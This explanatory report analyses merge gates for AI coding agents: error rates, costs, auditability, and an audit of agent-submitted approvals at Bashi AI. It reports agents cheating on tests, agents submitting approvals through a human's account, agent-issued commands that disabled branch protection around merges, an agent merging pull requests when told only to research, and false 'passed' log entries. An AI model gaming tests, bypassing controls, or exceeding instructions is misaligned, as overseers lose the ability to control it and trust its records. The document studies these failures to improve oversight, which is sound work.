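One test suite can make both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while a process that relied mainly on agents did so in 4.1%. Models may therefore miss many weak tests when they audit a gate.

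People might stop trusting a fairly good check because most of its blocks can be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patches are faulty, and a check catches 90% of those but also stops 10% of the good ones. It will block 45 faulty patches and 95 good ones, so about two thirds of its blocks are false. An engineer who sees mostly false blocks may start to override them all. Benchmarks can't show how a team reacts to false blocks, and little published research measures this for gates on agents' work.

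A common exception is to rerun a failed test. This makes sense when the network caused the failure, but it also lets some faulty patches through. If a timing error in a patch makes a test fail 70% of the time, the patch has a 30% chance of passing on one run and an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least once in five. A team can limit the damage by allowing reruns only for known network errors, giving every exception an expiry date and counting how often people use it.

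False blocks can also lead to cheating. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues and by Vaid, no honest solution could pass, so the cheating rates show how agents respond when a check is wrong. Letting agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person can greatly reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

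### Thresholds that nobody discussed

Every threshold trades false passes against false blocks, even if nobody chose the trade deliberately. Suppose a human review costs the shop $50 and would catch any fault. Review is worthwhile when the chance of a failure multiplied by its average cost is more than $50. If the shop skips review whenever the chance of failure is below 2%, it is acting as though an average failure costs $2,500. If a faulty checkout costs $20,000, the cut-off should be 0.25%.

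An engineer may have picked 2% because it kept the review queue short. In that case, programmers wait less, while customers bear more of the risk. Besides discouraging tests, the fifty-line limit favours anyone who splits a large change into small ones. Five patches of 40 lines can all pass unreviewed, although the same 200 lines in one patch would go to a person. Counting lines per task would prevent this, but the shop would still have to decide how much unreviewed change to accept.

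### Tests the agent cannot see or edit

If agents can't change the tests, they lose one way of cheating. In the shop, the runner can take its tests from the main branch, and the gate can send a person any patch that changes a test. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests helped most with models that usually cheated by editing tests, but didn't stop other kinds of cheating.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. It also lowered performance on ordinary tasks, because agents often need test results to correct their mistakes. And if a hidden test requires an unmentioned function name, the agent has no way to discover it. A team could let agents see most tests and keep a few hidden for the final decision. It would have to replace the hidden tests over time, since every rejection reveals something about them.

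Adding more visible tests gives mixed results. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents increasingly demanding visible tests while keeping the hidden tests the same. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank on some tasks but barely changed on several others. Richer tests could backfire when the work was too hard for the agent.

### Checks from outside the change

A better check for patch C would count charges at a simulated bank. The agent that wrote the patch doesn't control the simulator, and the count is much closer to what customers care about than the text on a receipt. But the real bank may handle a lost connection differently from the simulator.

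A model can help write stronger tests if something else checks them. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a model edits copies of a project's tests. The system accepts the new tests only if the known correct fix passes and the original faulty code fails. This guards against tests that are too strict, though a different correct fix might still fail an accepted test.

Wang and colleagues had a model write tests on which an agent's patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. The shop has no known correct fix for a new bug, but it could compare its three rival patches with each other in the same way. A test that counted charges would find one for patch A and two for patch C, and a person could quickly say which is right. This method would not catch a mistake that all three agents made.

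### A model reviewer that can only block

For faults that no test covers, the shop can add a model reviewer that may refuse a patch but can't admit one that the coded checks reject. A model reviewer in Vaid's experiments approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, where it was almost always labelled as rejected. An orchestrator should therefore probably hide rejected patches from other agents. In one of Vaid's comparisons, an honest agent's warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18.

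Model reviewers may miss more cheating in realistic code. Zhong and colleagues' monitor models detected 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% in large code bases.

A model that can refuse patches but not approve them can still favor some kinds of patches over others. Suppose 200 equally sound patches pass the coded checks, half with long explanations and half with short ones. If the model refuses 5% of those with long explanations and 20% of those with short ones, 95 and 80 patches merge, and the share with long explanations rises from 50% to 54%. If agents can revise and resubmit, they may also learn to write longer explanations.

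A reviewer can determine which patch merges by refusing others, without approving any. Suppose the shop's program submits candidates one at a time, shortest first, until one passes. If two sound patches meet every coded rule and the reviewer refuses the first, the second merges.

A human author may dispute an unfair refusal, but an agent will usually just try again, so the team has to run swap tests to detect the preference. The team also needs a way for a person to overturn a refusal, though people can overuse this exception too.

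### Sampling by people

People can catch what the tests and the reviewer both miss by examining a random sample of merged patches. If 2% of merged patches are faulty, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The people may not recognise the fault. The four maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without being told who wrote them, and accepted only about 68%. They couldn't run the usual tests, and the issues were old, so ordinary reviews may be more consistent. But if reviewers in the shop were equally strict, then in a sample of 149 patches they would reject about 47 of the 146 sound ones and any of the three faulty ones they noticed, so most rejections would reflect differences in taste.

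The maintainers agreed more about substance. They rated about 85% of the human-written patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The shop could therefore ask its reviewers a narrower question than whether they would merge the patch, such as whether any customer could still pay twice.

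## What do the two designs cost in time and money?

A coded gate decides almost instantly, while a model takes seconds or minutes. But a pull request often spends most of its time waiting for a person, so a slower check can get work merged sooner if it sends fewer patches to a person.

A gate can cause three kinds of delay. The check takes time to run. If it escalates the patch, the patch waits for a person. If it decides wrongly, someone has to redo work, such as an agent rewriting a patch that was fine or an engineer repairing a broken checkout. The first two determine the average time to a decision:

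expected wait = check time + escalation rate × human wait

### A slow check that saves time and one that wastes it

Suppose the shop's coded rules send 60% of pull requests to a person, who takes 2.3 hours to respond. The average wait per pull request is 0.6 × 2.3 = 1.38 hours. The shop then adds a model rating that takes 10 seconds and cuts escalation to 40%. The average wait falls by 27 minutes, to about 0.92 hours.

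Suppose a gate checks each of the 200 tool calls an agent makes in one session. Coded checks take a fraction of a second in total, while a 3-second model check on each call adds 10 minutes. If the rules already settle nearly every call without a person, using a model can save little time spent waiting for human approval.

These inputs are illustrative. The 2.3 hours is the median merge time for low-risk pull requests that people reviewed in Vercel's trial, so it includes more than the wait for a reviewer.

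A model check saves time when the reduction in the escalation rate, multiplied by the wait for a human, exceeds the time the check takes. With a 2.3-hour wait, a 10-second rating saves time if it prevents escalation of more than about one in 800 pull requests. If a developer at the keyboard answers a prompt in 20 seconds, a 3-second check saves time only if it prevents prompts on more than 15% of calls.

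A model can also review a pull request while the tests run. If the tests take 15 minutes, a four-minute review adds no delay. An agent usually can't work ahead, because it needs the result of one tool call to choose the next.

### How fast the checks are

Policy engines, which check requests against a set of rules, are fast enough that their running time rarely matters. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* reports a median of 0.005 milliseconds for one rule and 0.019 for a hundred. Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, reports under 0.1 milliseconds for the policy check on each agent action. The coded guards in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), which search an agent's text for sensitive material and repair failed tool calls, took 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds on average. These times exclude gathering the facts, such as by running tests, which both designs require.

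A model takes seconds to check a single action. In *PowerLens* (2026), a system of agents that manage a phone's battery, the verification step took 2.4 seconds and cost $0.0009. *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity* (2026) compared both kinds of check in one system. A coded decision took 0.14 milliseconds, while a model's self-evaluation took 2.0 to 4.7 seconds. The 3 seconds in the tool-call example is therefore realistic.

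Reviewing a whole pull request takes minutes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) covers 131,246 reviews by teams of agents in one month. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98. The slowest 1% took more than 10 minutes, and the most expensive 1% cost more than $4.45. The system repeats the review when the author changes the pull request, so each pull request was reviewed 2.7 times on average, at a mean total cost of about $3.25. The more thorough product in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* averages about 20 minutes and $15 to $25 per review. Vercel's risk ratings cost far less, at about $0.054 each.

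### Using the model only where rules run out

Code can reduce these costs by deciding when to call a model. At Cloudflare, a program counts the changed lines and files. A change of at most ten lines usually gets two agents and costs $0.20 on average, while a large or security-related change gets the full team and costs $1.68. If every review had cost $1.68, the month's bill would have been about $220,000 instead of $156,000. That difference probably overstates the saving, because small changes would be cheaper to review even with the full team.

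Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement for tool calls. Coded rules allow actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. For other calls, a model gives a one-word decision to block or allow, and it reasons at length only if that decision is to block. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the first decision wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the reasoning step reduced this to 0.4%.

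Suppose the short verdict takes half a second and the reasoning takes 3 seconds. For 200 harmless calls, the model would reason through 17, and the checks would take about two and a half minutes, compared with 10 if it reasoned through every call. Coded rules would reduce this further. Without the reasoning, the agent would have to find another way to proceed about 17 times instead of about once. If each retry takes 30 seconds, the reasoning saves roughly eight minutes of rework.

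The time saved comes with more false passes. On 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the short verdict missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

In *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026), coded checks also settle most actions. A classifier first compares each action with patterns from earlier legitimate runs. If the result is unclear, a program checks whether the action's sensitive details are already known and come from trusted sources. A model judges only the small fraction of actions that remain unclear.

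Approval is only part of the overhead on a tool call. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, found that in OpenAI's Codex the wait for a tool's result can be much longer than the tool takes to run. It recommends speeding up automatic approval and reducing overhead in the software that handles each call.

### Human waits grow with the queue

Coding agents have lengthened the wait for human review at some companies. At the software company Assembled, the median time to a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after engineers adopted them, according to co-founder John Wang's *Code review bottlenecks* (2026). Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which the time to first review roughly doubled as teams went from low to high use of AI.

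The wait also depends on the escalation rate, because escalated patches join the same queue. If patches arrive at random and review times vary randomly, a standard result for a single queue gives

average human wait = 1 / (reviews possible per day − patches escalated per day)

Suppose the shop receives 75 pull requests a day and its reviewers can handle 50. Escalating 60% sends them 45 a day, and each waits 1.6 hours, a fifth of a working day. Escalating 40% sends them 30 a day, and each waits 0.4 hours. The average wait across all pull requests falls 83%, from 0.96 hours to 0.16. If the human wait were fixed, the same cut in escalation would reduce the average wait by only a third.

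A shorter queue doesn't guarantee that people spend less time overall. Osmani, Lunt and Wang therefore count the hours engineers later spend repairing faulty changes as well as the hours they spend on review. They treat a rise in reverts or incidents as a sign that work has only moved from review to repair. Suppose the shop skips a 15-minute review on an extra 20% of its patches, which saves an average of 3 minutes per patch. If a bad merge takes 10 hours to repair, one additional bad merge in every 200 patches cancels the saving. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports a 35% cut in median review time for RADAR, but that figure doesn't include time spent on such repairs.

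### Delay in merging

A program that merges by voting normally waits for the slowest agent. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question after 4, 6 and 20 minutes. If the first two agree, the third can't change the majority, so the program can stop at 6 minutes. If each agent is right 70% of the time, independently, the first two agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The average wait is then 0.58 × 6 + 0.42 × 20 = 11.9 minutes instead of 20.

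The shop's rule keeps the passing patch with the fewest changed lines, so all three agents have to finish in case the last patch is the smallest. Taking the first patch that passes would allow the run to stop early, but it favours fast agents.

A model that merges outputs has to wait for them, read them all and write a new one. Cloudflare's coordinator reads the findings of up to seven reviewers, removes duplicates, checks doubtful findings against the code and writes the final comment. It produces almost half of all output tokens. About 52% of the cost goes to the most expensive models, which Cloudflare by default reserves for this job, so merging and judging the findings costs roughly as much as producing them. Merging with code would avoid nearly all of that cost, and Bernstein's developers gave token use as one reason for choosing code. But a simple program wouldn't recognise that two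 differently worded reports describe the same bug.

Cloudflare limits the delay with deadlines. Most reviewers get 5 minutes, and the program stops any that produce no output for 60 seconds. If it stops a security reviewer, the merge step should treat the security result as unknown, not clean.

A model could also skip some reading. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) tested policies that let one agent ignore another's message when a quick probe predicts that this is safe. On two sets of science questions, every policy saved time, even after counting the time the probe took. On a harder benchmark, the saving was clear only when the agents communicated in ordinary text.

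### When human review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a patch causes harm, L the loss if it does, h the cost of a review and r the share of faults that a review catches. Without a review, the expected cost is pL. With one, it is h + p(1 − r)L, because some faults still get through. Review is cheaper when

p > h / (rL)

If a review costs $50, a failure costs $5,000 and reviewers catch half of all faults, the shop should ask for a review when the chance of harm is above 50 / (0.5 × 5,000) = 2%.

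One experiment suggests that r can be very low for routine approvals. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one of their permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model check blocked 89% of the same commands.

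| Share of faults caught (r) | Probability of harm above which a $50 review pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 17% | 5.9% |
| 13.6% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 20% |

The lower rows point to a risk in code review but can't be used to estimate its size, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and people give a command prompt less attention than a patch. Anthropic also sells the model check, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The decline over a session still matters for gate design, because each extra escalation adds a review and may make later reviews less careful.

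The formula also applies to model reviewers if h includes the cost of their delays and false blocks. Without those costs, a $20 model review that catches half of all faults is worth paying for when the chance of harm is above 0.8%. Each kind of review also affects whether the other is worth paying for. If a patch has a 3% chance of causing harm and this model reviewer passes it, the chance falls to about 1.5%, below the 2% threshold for human review.

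For some work, L is too large or uncertain for an average to be useful. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. The engineer checks every tool call by hand when a session can change production infrastructure.

The formula also leaves out what reviewers learn. Code review spreads knowledge of the code through a team, and Meta's paper warns that expanding automation could reduce this benefit.

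### The cost of keeping rules up to date

People have to write and repair the rules in a coded gate, but supporters of these gates tend to count only the time a rule takes to run. A new tool or folder may need a new rule, and an old rule may start blocking good work when the code changes. Sequeira and colleagues, who are promoting a system that learns its limits from past runs, object that people have to check handwritten policies manually and write a separate one for each agent. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which confine what an agent can reach, as safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

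The cost of maintaining rules depends mainly on how often they need to change, while the cost of using a model grows with every decision. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends four hours a month on the shop's rules. With 1,600 pull requests a month, upkeep costs $0.25 per pull request, more than four times the price of one of Vercel's ratings. If the same work maintained rules for two million tool calls a month, it would cost $0.0002 per call, less than a quarter of the cost of one model check in *PowerLens*.

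People can avoid upkeep by writing broad rules, which make a gate that is fast and deterministic but checks very little. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rules for which shell commands to allow without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything.

Gates that rely on a model need upkeep too. Vercel spent three weeks tuning its prompt. If that took one engineer's full time at $100 an hour, it cost $12,000, as much as four and a half years of ratings at the reported $51 a week. Benjamin Stark writes that a platform team owns the gate at the software company Ona, and that a senior manager must approve any change to its criteria or prompt. Ona treats a change of model as a material change to the policy. Cloudflare had to build a system that switches to another model when a provider fails.

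Models can reduce the work of writing rules, as they do for Larson's scripts, but people still have to check the results. Yu and colleagues caught their faulty telecoms rule only by replaying old conversations. The shop would likewise need to keep a set of old patches and rerun them whenever a rule changed.

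## What can an auditor reconstruct afterwards?

Suppose customers of the online shop report double charges six months after patch A merged, and an auditor wants to know how the patch got in. The auditor needs to find out what the gate decided, on what inputs, by which rule, and who or what made the decision. A decision record stores the answers for one decision. How complete they can be depends on the kind of gate:

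| Question | Coded gate | Model gate |
|---|---|---|
| What was decided? | The outcome and the exact commit | The same, if the team stores the model's reply |
| On what inputs? | The test result, the line count and other stored facts | Everything the model read, including its instructions and any files it looked up |
| By which rule? | The policy version, which the auditor can run again | The prompt and the model version, which don't fully determine the outcome |
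| By whom? | The rule, plus the accounts whose approvals it counted | The model, plus the account it used |

With a coded gate, an auditor can answer the first three questions well, although rerunning the old policy on the recorded facts doesn't show that they were true. When the code decides based on a model's rating, the auditor can confirm that a rating of 12 is below the threshold of 20, but can't tell why the model gave that rating.

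### Running a model's decision again

An auditor can't rely on resending the same prompt to check a model's decision, because the reply often differs, even when the model's temperature setting is zero. A model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token, and temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At zero it always takes the most probable token, which should make the reply the same every time.

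Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes differences between repeated runs mainly to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change a sum. A typical program gets 0 from (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, but 0.1 from 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which it adds numbers. An auditor who reruns a request may therefore get a different result depending on how busy the server is. The numerical changes are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, such a change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch, but the user doesn't control which batch a request joins.

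Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

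*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem" and describes a method that enforces it only for requests that need it. The shop could use such a method for its gate alone, but only if it ran the model itself or its vendor offered the option. The shop would also need to keep the same hardware and software, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that users often can't control the hardware.

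Rounding is unlikely to change a one-word verdict if the model gives "approve" a probability of 95%. It matters more when the model reasons at length first, because one early change can alter the rest of the reasoning. If the shop's model were as consistent as Im's judge, about 29 of 1,600 monthly pull requests would get a different verdict on a second run.

The team should therefore store the model's original reply and not count on regenerating it. An auditor can still run the same prompt repeatedly to see how consistently the model approves the patch, though this won't explain why it did so originally. If the model approves patch A in 97 of 100 runs, the original approval was typical of that model and prompt. If it approves in 55, the decision was close to a coin toss.

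### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The team can also store a model's explanation of its decision, but that explanation is more text generated by the same model, and it may omit the factor that decided the outcome. When a coded gate reports which condition stopped a patch, that condition is the actual reason, because the program followed it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are "questionably faithful". A model may give a coherent but misleading reason, and asking it to explain may change the decision itself. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that even advanced reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

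Tapwal and colleagues tested five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. In one experiment, the researchers padded a summary with redundant text to see whether the models would reward the length and then justify it as "detail". They measured how often the explanations echoed the padding in this way:

| How the model judged | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|
| Gave a verdict and a short reason | 30% to 55% |
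| Worked through set criteria such as accuracy and fluency first | 48% to 70% |
| Wrote notes with quotations first, then scored from those notes alone | 15% to 26% |

Asking for a verdict on set criteria made the explanations less trustworthy, while fixing the evidence in advance made them more trustworthy. In another experiment, the models saw false labels for who had written each summary, then the true ones. They changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts when they had fixed the evidence first, compared with 75% to 85% under the other two methods. The researchers didn't test how often the models would change their verdicts if asked again with the same labels, so some of these changes may be noise. The study also covers only summaries, reports no confidence intervals, and uses models far weaker than those a company would use as a gate today.

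Estimates of faithfulness also depend on the method, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues. It cites a 2025 post in which Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng, of the evaluation organisation METR, say that a model's step-by-step reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful.

An auditor can use a model's explanation without trusting it as an account of why the model made its decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) separates these two uses and accepts that a plausible rationale can help communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis. If the model writes that patch A blocks a second charge with the same order number, the auditor can check that claim against the code, whatever led the model to approve the patch.

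A person's approval often documents less. A click on GitHub records an account, a commit and a time. Before Vercel's trial, reviewers left no comment on more than half of the pull requests they approved. People's explanations can be unfaithful too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave wrong reasons for their choices. A model's written rationale is therefore often a better record than a click alone, if the auditor checks its claims.

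The auditor can also check a stated reason by removing the evidence it cites. If the model says it approved patch A because a test covers repeat charges, the auditor can delete that test and ask again. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against relying on single runs, since the reply may change by chance. Seemingly unrelated prompt changes can also affect the decision, so the auditor needs to run the check many times and compare the results with runs where something irrelevant was deleted.

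### 71 approvals at Bashi AI

The best evidence on who made a decision comes from Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), by the company's technical lead, covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji and two engineers wrote most of the code with Anthropic's Claude Code. Using explicit markers or inference, Manji identified agent involvement in at least 657 of the pull requests.

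None of Manji's agents had its own GitHub account. They worked through Manji's, which had permission to open, approve and merge pull requests and to change the branch protection rules.

From 3 October, GitHub's rules for the main branch required an approval from an account other than the author's and a successful run of one check. Excluding routine updates by a bot, 263 pull requests entered the main branch in the next two weeks, and all met both conditions. An engineer's account had approved 192 of them. The other 71, or 27%, had only an approval from Manji's account. An agent had submitted every one of those approvals, but GitHub's records show them as one colleague approving another's work. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it.

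Usually an agent reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the checks had passed and submitted the approval. Manji made the decision in some cases and left it to the agent in others, but did not record which. GitHub's record looks the same in both cases. The saved session transcripts show that an agent issued the command, but not who made the decision. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so an auditor the following year might not even learn that an agent was involved.

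### Rechecking every merge

Manji also wanted to know whether the gate had worked, without trusting GitHub's enforcement or the agents' logs. A program went through GitHub's records for each pull request in these steps:

1. It notes the author, the time of the merge and the last commit before the merge.
2. It collects approvals that other accounts gave before the merge. It ignores any that GitHub dismissed or that the same reviewer later replaced with a different verdict.
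3. It looks for an approval that names the last commit. An approval of an earlier version doesn't count.
4. It collects every run of the required check on that commit that started before the merge. If there are none, the pull request fails.
5. It takes the run that started last. That run must have succeeded, and it must have finished before the merge.
6. It passes the pull request only if both the approval and the check meet these conditions.

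By default, GitHub returns only the latest attempt at each check, so a successful rerun after the merge could hide an earlier failure. The program therefore requests every attempt. The recheck takes about a thousand read-only requests, so a team could easily run it every week.

| Period and destination | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
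| Enforced, from 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

During setup, administrators could merge without approval, and most merges had none. The later failures are more interesting because by then the team was trying to follow the rule.

### How changes got around the gate

On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, during a security emergency that the team had recorded, scripts exempted administrators from the rules just before a merge and removed the exemption just after. During the transition, 17 changes entered the main or production branch without prior approval. Reviewers later approved 13 of them, but never the other four. Agents had issued every protection change that Manji found in the transcripts. An auditor who checked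 GitHub's settings later would have seen only the current ones, with the protection on.

On 1 October, the merge script wrongly recorded in the company's log that four pull requests had passed the required check. Three had failed it, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The script had read each pull request's combined status instead of the required check on its last commit. Protection was off at the time, so nothing else stopped the merges. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the changes themselves may have been harmless.

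The six failures in other branches came from a single command on 14 October. An agent had split a large change into a chain of eight pull requests. It merged seven of them into one another in 58 seconds, through unprotected working branches. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so six merged with approvals of an earlier version, and their checks started about 8 to 11 minutes too late. All six checks later passed, and the combined change then went through the gate properly. The company's policy allowed this, but GitHub's history attributes the agent's seven merges to the technical lead.

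Written instructions did not prevent such actions. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji's team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents between 21 September and 8 October. Only three were fully backed by a mechanism, and seven were partly backed. The other 35 existed only as text, which a later agent would see only if someone gave it the file.

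### What the 71 approvals can and cannot show

The study covers one company with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji studied their own account, chose which incidents to record, and manages the two engineers who answered the study's survey. A model helped analyse the data and classify the 45 corrections. The main finding reflects badly on the company's practice, so a wish to look good is unlikely to explain it, but an outsider should still repeat the recheck.

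Some of the 71 approvals relayed Manji's decisions, so an auditor can't assume that all 71 were made without a person. Nor can an auditor tell whether a person read the code before each of the other 192. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checking their findings and deciding what to post. That engineer also approved two pull requests on condition that a fix came first. Both merged without the fix, because GitHub counts a conditional approval as an approval.

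Bashi AI's gate applied its rule correctly to all 263 merges. The rule checked whether a second account had approved the commit, but the company wanted to know whether a second person had judged the change. A deterministic gate can confirm its inputs, such as a recorded approval, but not whether anyone exercised judgement in producing them.

### Identities, revisions and controls out of reach

Manji recommends giving each agent role its own account, so that the record separates agents from people. On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, so the approval rule also has to exclude agents, for instance by requiring a code owner's approval and listing only people as code owners. Agents can still comment, commit code and merge.

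The person's approval also has to come through a channel that agents can't use. If an agent can act through the person's logged-in account, its approvals will look like the person's, as they did at Bashi AI. If an agent writes "approved on Manji's instruction" in a note, the auditor has only the agent's claim that Manji approved.

Approvals, like test results, should apply to one exact commit. GitHub enforced this on Bashi AI's protected branches by dismissing approvals whenever the code changed. From 28 September it dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, and reviewers approved 83 of those pull requests again before they merged. A merge script should read the named check on the final commit and ignore any summary status. A reviewer who wants something fixed first should request changes, which blocks the merge, instead of approving with a comment.

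Agents should not be able to change the controls that apply to them. Only people should have permission to change branch protection, and they should record the date and reason for each change in a log that agents can't edit. Agents helped write Bashi AI's change log, where the four false passes appeared.

Three days after the study ended, the company had corrected its merge script, but its agents still used Manji's account. Manji planned to give them their own identity before the audit, so there are no results yet. The change will take some of Manji's time, since the 71 approvals fell within ten working days and Manji would have had to give about seven more a day in person. A person who clicks through approvals quickly would produce a cleaner record without much more scrutiny, so Manji also suggests occasionally asking reviewers what they read and what they rely on.

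### What SOC 2 and the EU AI Act ask for

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted evidence that it protects their documents. SOC 2 is an auditing standard, not a law. Its criterion on changes, CC8.1, expects a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but doesn't require two people to review each change. Bashi AI chose to use approvals by a second account as evidence, so it must be able to defend what those approvals mean.

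Manji expects an auditor to examine the changes that reached production and to assume that the technical lead submitted the approvals, so Manji proposes to disclose that agents submitted them. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. The 17 merges without prior approval would probably fall under the criterion's emergency provisions, which treat a late approval under a recorded procedure as a different finding from no approval. No auditor has yet assessed any of this.

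The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Companies that use the systems have a similar duty, and must also assign competent people to oversee them (European Commission, *Article 26*). Under Article 14, those people should be able to understand a system's limits, override its outputs and interrupt it, according to the law firm DLA Piper. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

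None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Most of the Act's other rules already apply, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) that was updated in October 2026. For example, companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

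Even in 2027, the shop's merge gate would probably not count as high-risk. The National Law Review's list of Annex III uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but approving changes to a shop's code is none of these. A gate that decided which job applicants to reject would fall under employment. Bashi AI's product is closer to being high-risk because it supports lending decisions, but the Act's credit category concerns individual people, so the product's status depends largely on whether the borrowers are individuals.

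Where the duties apply, a log could meet Article 12 without showing who made a decision. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the article expressly requires the log to identify the people who verified the results.
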